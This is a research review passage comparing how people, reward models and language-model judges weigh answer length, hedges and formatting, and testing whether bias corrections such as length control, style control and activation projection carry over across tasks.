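Clinicians who write replies themselves may keep them short partly to save time. The length of a clinician's reply, with or without a draft, is therefore a poor measure of the length the clinician thinks best. Similarly, *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that therapists' answers were shorter and contained fewer hedges than those of three language models, but this does not show which answers therapists or their clients would prefer.

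Clinicians' comments on notes from patient visits are better evidence of a preference. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, several said they condensed AI drafts because they were repetitive or too long for other clinicians or patients to read. One called the drafts "too wordy and paragraphy". Their reasons fit the reading-effort account, but clinical notes also follow professional conventions that don't apply to patient messages.

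### Do higher stakes change the preference?

Almost no evidence separates the effect of stakes from the effects of the task and the rater's expertise. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In this survey, 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system read replies to hypothetical messages about a routine medication refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either GPT-3.5 or physicians wrote each reply. The researchers also varied whether they told participants that the author was human, told them that it was an AI, or said nothing about the author.

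Participants rated the AI replies higher no matter what they read about the author. On five-point scales, the difference was 0.30 points for satisfaction (95% interval 0.23 to 0.37), 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for feeling cared for. Cavalier and colleagues report that the preference held however serious the topic was.

The survey did not control for length. The AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed, and the researchers think the replies probably also seemed more empathetic. Any of these differences could explain the higher ratings, so the survey did not measure a preference for length at any level of seriousness.

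The survey also does not rule out that seriousness changes the size of the preference. Cavalier and colleagues found no significant interaction between seriousness and the effect of disclosing the author, but they do not report whether seriousness changed the effect of who actually wrote the reply. With about 3,300 ratings, the survey could probably have detected a large change. A rough calculation from the published interval puts the margin of error for a difference between two topics at about 0.17 points, so it would have been hard to miss if the preference had disappeared on one topic.

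Even a clear change between topics would be hard to attribute to the stakes. A refill request needs only a short confirmation, while a message about a possible cancer needs explanation and reassurance. The researchers also used different replies for each topic, and the model may have written a better reply about the scan than about the refill.

Other studies cover high-stakes subjects but don't vary the stakes. *Preferred, Not Safer*, which found that preferred clinical answers were longer even when they were no safer, also compared short cases with long ones. Models made more accuracy errors and more potentially harmful errors on the long cases. For both short and long cases, answers that did better on safety-critical points tended to rank lower in preference. However, case length is a rough measure of complexity, and a short case can be just as dangerous as a long one.

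The signalling account predicts that people will check more when they have something to lose by choosing badly. Duke's participants and the lawyers who favoured longer drafts were judging text on serious topics, but the participants were not waiting for scan results and no client depended on the lawyers' choices. These studies therefore cannot test that prediction.

Clinicians who send AI drafts to real patients are responsible for the advice, so they have something to lose. Their frequent editing fits the prediction that high stakes lead to more checking. But they also know more medicine than the public raters, have less time, and are writing a reply rather than rating one, so their editing cannot show which of these differences matters.

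## Automated raters: reward models and language-model judges

Researchers can give every automated rater the same texts, in thousands of pairs that differ in a single feature. This removes much of the confounding that makes comparisons of human groups hard to interpret. Even with the same answers, some automated raters favour the longer version and others the shorter one. These preferences depend on training data, scoring rules and earlier corrections, so a rater's preference for longer or shorter answers is not reliable evidence of what people prefer.

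### Length and correctness in reward models

*One Bias After Another* tested for length bias on school mathematics problems, because a solution can get longer without becoming more or less correct. A small language model wrote concise correct solutions, incorrect solutions and verbose correct solutions, which averaged 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. Five reward models scored all three types. A reward model without a length bias would be equally accurate whether the correct solutions were concise or verbose.

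| Reward model | Prefers concise correct solution to incorrect one | Prefers verbose correct solution to incorrect one | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length. Its 83.7% therefore reflects a preference for longer solutions rather than an ability to check mathematics. If the incorrect solutions had been longer, DeBERTa would probably have been wrong most of the time.

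The four newer models were much better at recognising correct solutions, but all of them became less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the incorrect solution higher 44% of the time when the correct one was verbose, up from 19% when it was concise. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove a preference for verbosity. That is plausible, but the newer models also differ from DeBERTa in other ways, and the study did not compare the same model trained with and without the curation.

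Scoring the verbose solution below the concise one may be reasonable, because the verbose one takes longer to read and the small model that wrote it may have made it less clear. But a rater makes an error if it scores a wrong solution above a right one because the right one is long.

The same four models seemed to favour longer answers on RewardBench2, a benchmark that mixes many kinds of request. All five models tended to give longer answers higher rewards, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool answers to different prompts, so they also reflect which prompts attract long answers and whether the longer answers were better. When the researchers compared 64 answers to each prompt from another benchmark, before applying their own correction, the correlations had an average absolute value of only 0.10. The newer models may favour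 length on some tasks and penalise it in mathematics, or the pooled correlations may mostly reflect something other than length.

### Hedged answers in reward models

To test hedging, the researchers opened some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". They set out how a reward model that is capable of the task should score the four possible answers:

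r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Here r is the reward, C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and U marks a hedge. Under this standard, a model may score a direct correct answer higher than a hedged correct one. But any correct answer should score at least as high as any incorrect one, and a hedge should not lower the score of an incorrect answer.

On most questions, all five models broke the rule that an incorrect answer should rank higher when it is hedged. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and question set, they chose the hedged version of an incorrect answer less than 40% of the time, and in one combination less than 1% of the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The loss was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the others. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged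 correct answer to a direct incorrect one only 26.5% of the time.

The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. It preferred the hedged version of an incorrect answer 62.6% of the time. When it could identify the correct answer without hedges, it chose the direct version of that answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 23.5% when it could not. This resembles the result for vaccine and weather evidence, where readers who doubted a claim trusted it more when it came with a statement of uncertainty.

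The direction of reward models' preferences is much more consistent for hedging than for length, but the researchers tested only one main wording of a hedge. That wording expresses the speaker's own doubt, and hedges of this kind also lowered people's ratings of human advisers. It is unclear from the results how reward models would treat a statement such as "There is a 57% chance", which people rated above a definite prediction.

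### Padding, summaries and medical answers

Language-model judges differ in a similar way. *Judging the Judges* tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The length-bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The paper also found that most judges strongly preferred markdown.

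| Judge | Bias score | Choices of longer answer minus choices of shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −6 |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer answers. Claude's apparent preference for shorter ones rests on a difference of six choices, which could easily be chance. There is therefore stronger evidence that the judges differ than that any of them dislikes length. In 25 further pairs, the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So GPT-4o and Claude rewarded longer answers when the extra text was needed.

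Judges may also favour length in tasks that call for brevity. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. When the researchers had the models rewrite their summaries to a tenth of the article's length, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Some of the remaining preference may be for content, since the summaries still differed slightly in length and may have covered different material.

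When the summaries were nearly equal in length and the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed which summary won in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that position decides the result when a judge detects little difference in quality. They did not collect human judgments, so the study cannot show whether readers would also have favoured the longer summaries. Crowdworkers' scores for a different set of news summaries were almost unrelated to length.

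The largest association between length and rank comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better (95% interval 1.20 to 1.43), where the largest possible difference was seven places. The estimate compares answers ranked by the same judge for the same question, and accounts for which model wrote each answer and its position in the list. In simulated consultations with patients, the improvement was 1.66 to 3.00 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

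This is still an association, because nobody lengthened the answers while holding their content fixed. The judges also had to score completeness, which favours longer answers. That instruction is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since judges who ranked a sample of the answers without any criteria agreed with the original rankings on 91.5% of pairs. The physicians' review is incomplete, so it is unclear whether the longer answers were better. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long medical answers kept high scores even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions, a result that completeness cannot explain.

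### How counting errors can penalise length

Some automated raters penalise length because of how they calculate scores. Translation companies and researchers use *quality estimation* metrics to predict how good a translation is without comparing it with a reference version. Many of these metrics learn from or imitate a human procedure in which an annotator marks every error and adds up the penalties, with 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

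Suppose a translator makes one minor error in every 100 words. Annotators who count correctly will give a 100-word passage a penalty of 1 and a 500-word passage a penalty of 5, even though both have the same error rate. Few long passages in the training data will be free of errors, so a metric trained on these totals may learn to predict errors from length itself, and then give a long passage a lower score even when it has no errors.

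Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, tested this with professional translations that they treated as free of errors. They started with the first one or two sentences of a document and added the following ones in four steps. In all ten languages, all six metrics scored the longest passages lower than the shortest, by between 1.5 and 13.5 points on a 100-point scale. One minor error costs 4 points on that scale, so some metrics lowered the score by as much as several minor errors would. Some drop might be reasonable for a metric that misses some errors, because a longer passage is likely to contain more of them, but the researchers argue that the largest drops are too big for this to explain.

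They traced the cause in one metric, MetricX-24. Its training data contained few long passages without errors, and larger versions of the metric did not reliably have less bias. The researchers then trained a version to predict errors per unit of length:

error density = total error penalty / length

In the invented example, both passages have a density of 1 per 100 words. Training on density reduced the penalty for passages of more than three segments, which supports the explanation based on training data.

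Because this experiment lengthened the source text along with the translation, it doesn't show which of two translations of the same text a metric would rate higher. To test that, the researchers had a language model paraphrase translations and kept 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators had each judged equal in quality. The table gives the share of pairs in which a metric rated the shorter version higher, counting a tie as half.

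| Metric | Translations from English | Translations into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Judge based on Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Judge based on Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The first three metrics learned from annotated translations and tend to favour the shorter version, though some of the differences from 50% are small enough to be chance. Gemini favoured the longer version in both translation directions. The annotators considered the versions equally good, so this is better evidence of opposite biases than most comparisons of raters provide. Counting errors cannot be the only influence on length preference, because the Gemini judge also listed errors. The Llama and Qwen judges penalised longer passages in the first experiment but were close to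 neutral between paraphrases, so the effect of length also depends on whether the extra words translate more of the source or express the same content at greater length.

### Formatting preferences and their origin in training data

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's preferences with GPT-4's, using existing datasets. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the answers people chose averaged 192 words and those they rejected averaged 160. In comparisons GPT-4 judged for AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. People and GPT-4 both tended to choose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. The two datasets contain different prompts and answers, so differences in strength may not come from the raters alone.

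The researchers then tested seven models on pairs of answers that were identical except for one feature, with 200 pairs for each feature. The table shows how often each model preferred the answer with the feature, counting ties as half.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
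| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Six of the seven models preferred bold text, but the models split over emojis, with preferences ranging from 15% to 97%. Because the content was the same, these are reversals between raters and not responses to better answers. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that was retrained to reduce several other biases. Its preference for bold text was weaker than FsfairX's and its preference for lists was stronger, although the retraining had targeted neither.

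Very little training data can create such a preference. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every example containing lists from a training set and trained a reward model on the rest. The model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. The preference rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%, a few hundred pairs. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

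The added pairs all showed the same preference about lists, and the remaining data contained no lists that could offset it. Ordinary training data would be less uniform, so the same number of examples might have a smaller effect. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can develop a strong preference without a strong or widespread preference among the people whose choices it learned from.

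### Comparing automated raters with people

DeBERTa and the newer reward models responded to the same verbose solutions in opposite ways, so they cannot all match the preferences of any one group of people. Reward models also learn some preferences that did not come from people. UltraFeedback, the dataset that the list experiment started from, consists of GPT-4's judgments, so a reward model trained on it may reproduce GPT-4's preferences. The AlpacaEval comparisons suggest that these can be stronger than people's or differ from them. Researchers need to compare an automated rater's choices with people's before using it as evidence about people.

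*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for spoken dialogue, measuring length by the duration of each reply. The last column is the share of longer replies chosen minus the share of shorter replies chosen.

| Rater | Chose longer reply (95% interval) | Length preference in points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% (53.6 to 59.3) | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% (50.1 to 53.9) | 4.1 |
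| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% (55.2 to 59.0) | 14.2 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% (56.7 to 60.6) | 17.3 |

The evidence is weak for Du and colleagues' conclusion that model judges overvalue length more than people do. Only Qwen-Omni-Turbo had a preference of 17.3 points, and it chose the longer reply just 2.1 percentage points more often than people did (interval roughly −1.3 to 5.6). Gemini 2.5 Pro differed more clearly from people, but in the opposite direction, choosing longer replies 4.5 points less often (roughly 1.1 to 7.9). These intervals treat the raters as independent, and the raters may not have heard the same pairs. All four preferred longer replies, so the comparison shows no reversal.

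*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) examined cases in which a language-model judge disagreed with the human choice between two long written answers. GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of 419 disagreements (59%), Gemini 2.5 Flash in 248 of 432 (57%) and Llama 4 in 232 of 431 (54%). The Llama 4 result is compatible with no length preference. The other two suggest that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favour length more than people do, but the counts need a correction for how often people chose the shorter answer. If people chose it in most pairs, even a judge that made mistakes at random would pick the longer answer in most disagreements. The human choices also came partly from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer's popularity can depend on more than its text.

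One model's preference can also change with the material. GPT-4o was close to neutral between original and expanded answers in *Judging the Judges*, but when its judgments of naturally written answers differed from people's, it tended to favour the longer answer. It may reward the additional information in a naturally longer answer more than people do, while rewarding padding very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured expanded written answers but had the weakest length preference of the four raters in spoken dialogue.

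Automated raters' agreement with people also varies by feature. On the exaggerated answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, reward models disagreed with the human majority in about 15% of cases for list structure, but in more than half for jargon and vagueness. Language-model judges disagreed with it most on length and vagueness. A reward model could therefore stand in for these annotators fairly well in a study of lists, but on jargon or vagueness it would usually pick the answer most of them rejected.

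## Whether corrections carry over to new tasks and raters

Developers correct for surface features both when they rank models by votes and when they train models on preferences. Most of these corrections estimate one average effect and subtract it everywhere, which fails when the effect differs between tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unit of extra length raises an explanation's log-odds of winning by 0.4 and lowers a code edit's by 0.2, and that neither effect reflects quality. If 80% of the votes are on explanations, the average effect is 0.28.

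| Task | Effect of length before correction | Longer answer wins | Effect after subtracting 0.28 | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +0.40 | 60% | +0.12 | 53% |
| Code edit | −0.20 | 45% | −0.48 | 38% |

After the correction, the average effect of length is zero, so checking all the votes together would show no bias. But the bias against longer edits has more than doubled. The deduction would also remove any credit that longer explanations received for being more complete.

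### Corrected rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues describe style control as an adaptation to the Bradley-Terry model of an earlier correction for a language-model judge. That correction was made for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to a set of reference answers. A model could raise its score by writing longer answers. In 2024, Yann Dubois, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced length-controlled AlpacaEval, which uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

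Length control reduced the advantage of long answers but did not remove it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when it was instructed to write at different lengths. Researchers still use the benchmark to judge other corrections, including some of those below, so a correction can change its score by changing the length of answers.

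Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether style control makes a ranking more accurate by comparing three versions of the French arena's ranking with seven outside benchmarks. One version had no correction, one adjusted for the five formatting features, and one adjusted for all 13 features of presentation. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

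| Benchmark | What it tests | Models | No correction | Formatting | All 13 features | Change with formatting control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.014 (−0.079 to 0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.011 (−0.063 to 0.035) |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
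| LiveBench | A mix of tasks | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.142 (−0.485 to 0.097) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.049 (−0.367 to 0.209) |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.014 (−0.149 to 0.073) |
| Aider Polyglot | Code editing | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.036 (−0.314 to 0.199) |

Formatting control lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but every interval includes zero. The seven drops are weaker evidence of a real decline than seven independent drops would be, because the same two rankings and many of the same models appear in several rows.

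The 38 models matched to the broadest index also exclude some that style control moved furthest on the arena's live leaderboard, including GPT-5.3, which rose from 47th place to first, and Mistral Medium, which fell from second to 28th. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the correction moved these models in the right direction.

Even a clear result would not settle which ranking is better. Benchmarks like these mostly score correct solutions, whereas an arena measures what people prefer, so a model that explains things well may deserve votes without earning benchmark points. More capable models may also use more formatting. In the French data, models that used more formatting tended to have higher uncorrected ratings (correlation 0.60). If capable models do format more, removing the effect of formatting could lower agreement with benchmarks even if voters had no good reason to favor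 it.

Formatting control slightly raised agreement with LMArena, another arena. The correlation with LMArena's uncorrected overall ranking rose from 0.792 to 0.800, and the correlation with its style-controlled French ranking rose from 0.701 to 0.773. The intervals for both changes also include zero. Agreement with a style-controlled ranking should rise somewhat whether or not formatting biased the votes, because both rankings then adjust for similar features. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the corrected and uncorrected rankings side by side, which is sensible while nobody knows which is more accurate.

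None of this tests whether a correction fitted in one setting works in another. Each arena estimates new coefficients from its own votes, so only the procedure carries over. Arena had doubts about the procedure too when it stopped adjusting its search ranking by default.

### Length corrections in reward models

A mistaken correction can do more damage in training than in a ranking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of repetitions, a small error in the scores can lead to a consistent flaw in the model's answers.

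Bu and colleagues tested two existing length corrections on WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. One, called balancing, changes the training data so that longer and shorter answers win equally often at each length difference. The other, Odin, trains a reward model to score quality and length separately, then discards the length score. The table also includes the researchers' own adaptive method.

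| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balancing | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The balancing and Odin corrections more than doubled the error rate on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these prompts length-sensitive and conclude that the corrections suppress a legitimate preference. But they labelled the prompts by which answer won, so the pairs could include some where padding swayed people.

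Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, interpret a similar pattern in their results differently. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would be right on every pair where the longer answer won, so a model that loses accuracy on those pairs may have stopped using this shortcut. The longer answer won in 58% of their test pairs, so the shortcut also raises overall accuracy.

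The figures from Bu and colleagues partly support this reading. If both kinds of pair count equally, accuracy is 58.2% with no correction, 59.2% with balancing and 57.9% with Odin, so these two corrections mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how often the people who chose longer answers had good reason to, which the dataset does not record. The adaptive method did more than exchange errors, reaching 61.5% on the same measure.

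### Letting the prompt set the weight of length

The adaptive method keeps the length score and lets the prompt decide how much it counts. A shared language model reads the prompt and the answer, and two small output layers produce a quality score and a length score. Training rewards both scores for predicting people's choices. It also pushes the length score to rise with the number of tokens and the quality score to be unrelated to it. A third output layer reads only the prompt and produces a weight. The final reward is

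reward = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score

Suppose a long answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 2, and a short answer has a quality score of 1.2 and a length score of 1. If the prompt asks for a thorough explanation and length gets a weight of 0.5, the long answer has the higher reward, 2.0 to 1.7. If the prompt asks for a single fact and length gets a weight of 0.1, the short answer has the higher reward, 1.3 to 1.2. The formula also allows a negative weight, which would lower the reward as answers get longer.

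Bu and colleagues then trained a language model with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the results with those of the model trained without a correction. The last two columns give the corrected version's wins and losses. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Correction | Average answer in tokens | Prompts where people had chosen the longer answer | Prompts where people had chosen the shorter answer |
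|---|---|---|---|
| None | 261 | | |
| Balancing | 125 | 20% to 56% | 30% to 34% |
| Odin | 206 | 26% to 40% | 30% to 22% |
| Adaptive | 228 | 40% to 30% | 34% to 26% |

Odin's model lost more often than it won on one kind of prompt, and the reverse was true on the other. We would expect this from a uniform correction when the right length varies. However, these are single training runs, and the model that judged them may itself favour longer answers. The comparison also took each model at the same point in training, regardless of answer length. Lamparth and colleagues note that Odin's developers had found an advantage for it when they compared answers of the same length.

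The adaptive method's advantage over no correction did not carry over reliably when Bu and colleagues measured accuracy on two other datasets and with two other base models.

| Test | No correction | Balancing | Odin | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn dialogue | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Technical questions from Stack Exchange | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-8B as base model | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
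| Vicuna-13B as base model | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

The adaptive method beat both uniform corrections in every row, but it beat the uncorrected model only on dialogue. Balancing and Odin barely lowered scores on dialogue but lowered them by more than six points on technical questions, so a correction that looks harmless on one task can hurt performance on another. The datasets differ in both task and raters, so the tests do not separate the two effects.

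In a further check across four Reddit topics, the adaptive model relied more on length where people's ratings were more closely related to it. But reliance was measured as an absolute difference in accuracy, so a model that favoured long answers would get the same value as one that penalised them equally strongly. People's ratings also rose with length in all four topics, so the check did not include a case where the preference for length reversed.

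Zhao and colleagues let the correction per word vary with the length of the answer. They trained an ordinary reward model, fitted a small network to predict its scores from length alone, then trained the reward model to predict people's choices while making its scores unrelated to the network's predictions. The fitted curve rose steeply for short answers, flattened for longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly for the longest. A fixed deduction per word would therefore be too small for short answers and too large for long ones. But the correction depends only on the answer's length, so it is the same for a request for one fact as for a request for an essay.

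### Removing a direction from a reward model's activations

Subtracting a length bonus requires knowing how large it is and whether it is positive. *One Bias After Another* describes a method that avoids this by changing the reward model's *activations*, the long list of numbers that represents a prompt and answer inside the model just before it computes a score. The researchers used the school mathematics problems on which newer reward models had penalised verbosity. They averaged the activations for verbose correct solutions, did the same for concise ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction p that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every new answer:

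corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The term p · h measures how far the activations h point in the direction p. If h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the corrected activations would be (0, 4). The model computes its reward from the corrected activations, so it can't reward or penalise whatever p represented.

The next table shows the result on mathematics and RewardBench2, which played no part in finding the direction. The mathematics columns give accuracy with verbose correct solutions minus accuracy with concise ones, in percentage points. The RewardBench2 columns give the rank correlation between reward and length.

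| Reward model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | RewardBench2, before | RewardBench2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 0.267 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 0.465 | 0.496 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 0.369 | 0.441 |

On mathematics, the same procedure reduced preferences both for and against verbose solutions. Accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed, except in DeBERTa, where it fell from 49.5% to 45.8%.

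On RewardBench2, the correction worked as intended only for DeBERTa. The other models already gave higher rewards to longer answers, and the correction strengthened that tendency, significantly so for AllenAI-Llama-8B. *One Bias After Another* treats the increase as a success because these models had penalised length in mathematics. But correcting a length penalty on one task does not help on another task where the model may already favour longer answers. The correlations between length and reward pool different prompts, so it is unclear how much harm the correction did.

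Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers conclude that the correction does not significantly degrade the reward models, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points. Among the newer models, AllenAI-Llama-8B had both the largest rise in length correlation and the largest loss of accuracy, from 79.8% to 77.9%.

In another test, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five models. Because the best direction depends on the data, the researchers found a new one from other AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics. The test therefore shows that the correction carries over to new prompts of the same kind, but not whether it carries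 over to a new task.

The method gave more consistent results with hedging, where the original bias nearly always had the same sign. Before the correction, adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points. Afterwards, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points, and two models gained slightly. When the corrected and original models disagreed on RewardBench2, GPT-5.1 compared their choices and judged that the corrected models' choices expressed more uncertainty. This confirms that the correction affected hedging on new material, but not that it led to better choices.

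### Zero bias on average, opposite biases by task

Lamparth and colleagues give the clearest example of a correction that works on average but fails on particular tasks. They tested an existing method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length over a whole dataset and subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval, this cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. They then measured the correlation among 64 answers to the same prompt, which matters more because training and best-of-64 selection both compare answers within a prompt.

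| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

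After the correction, all four newer models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones in mathematics, even though the researchers had fitted a separate curve for each dataset. A possible reason is that a curve pooled across prompts mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. Harder mathematics problems, for example, may have longer solutions and lower rewards. The correction would then raise the rewards of longer answers, including long-winded solutions to any one problem.

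The practical effects were small. Length-controlled win rates against the uncorrected models ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%, and the largest drop in mathematical accuracy was 3.6 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Removing a direction from the activations left smaller correlations on both datasets. But both papers list Max Lamparth and Daniel Fein as their first two authors, and they ran the rival method at its default strength without tuning it.

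### When a correction shifts the problem elsewhere

A correction can also change features that it does not target. Lamparth and colleagues call this *bias substitution* and tested for it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a length penalty:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

With the length penalty λ set to 8, an answer 50 tokens longer loses 4 points. The reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B. At each of 600 steps, the language model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The researchers ran this training four times for each of three values of λ. The trained models then answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and open questions from TriviaQA, for which they also stated how confident they were. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

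| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on multiple choice | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct on open questions | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% (71–74) | 71% (67–74) | 65% (62–69) |

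The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At its strongest, it also made the model less accurate on open questions, more confident, and less likely to be right when it was more confident than usual. The penalty was responsible for these changes, since training without it had little effect on accuracy or confidence. Multiple-choice scores showed no harm. Sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user objects to an answer, did not change significantly.

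Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty led the model to drop hedges, which add length and tend to lower reward-model scores anyway. This is plausible, but they did not count hedges or test whether the model came to rely more on confidence to earn its reward. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. Much of the apparent overconfidence therefore arose because the model became less accurate without lowering its stated confidence. The wide interval for accuracy suggests that the four runs differed considerably, and the experiment covers only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

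The researchers classify the outcome of a correction by whether the true quality of the trained model's answers changed and whether any other surface feature did.

| True quality | Other surface features unchanged | Another surface feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Contaminated success |
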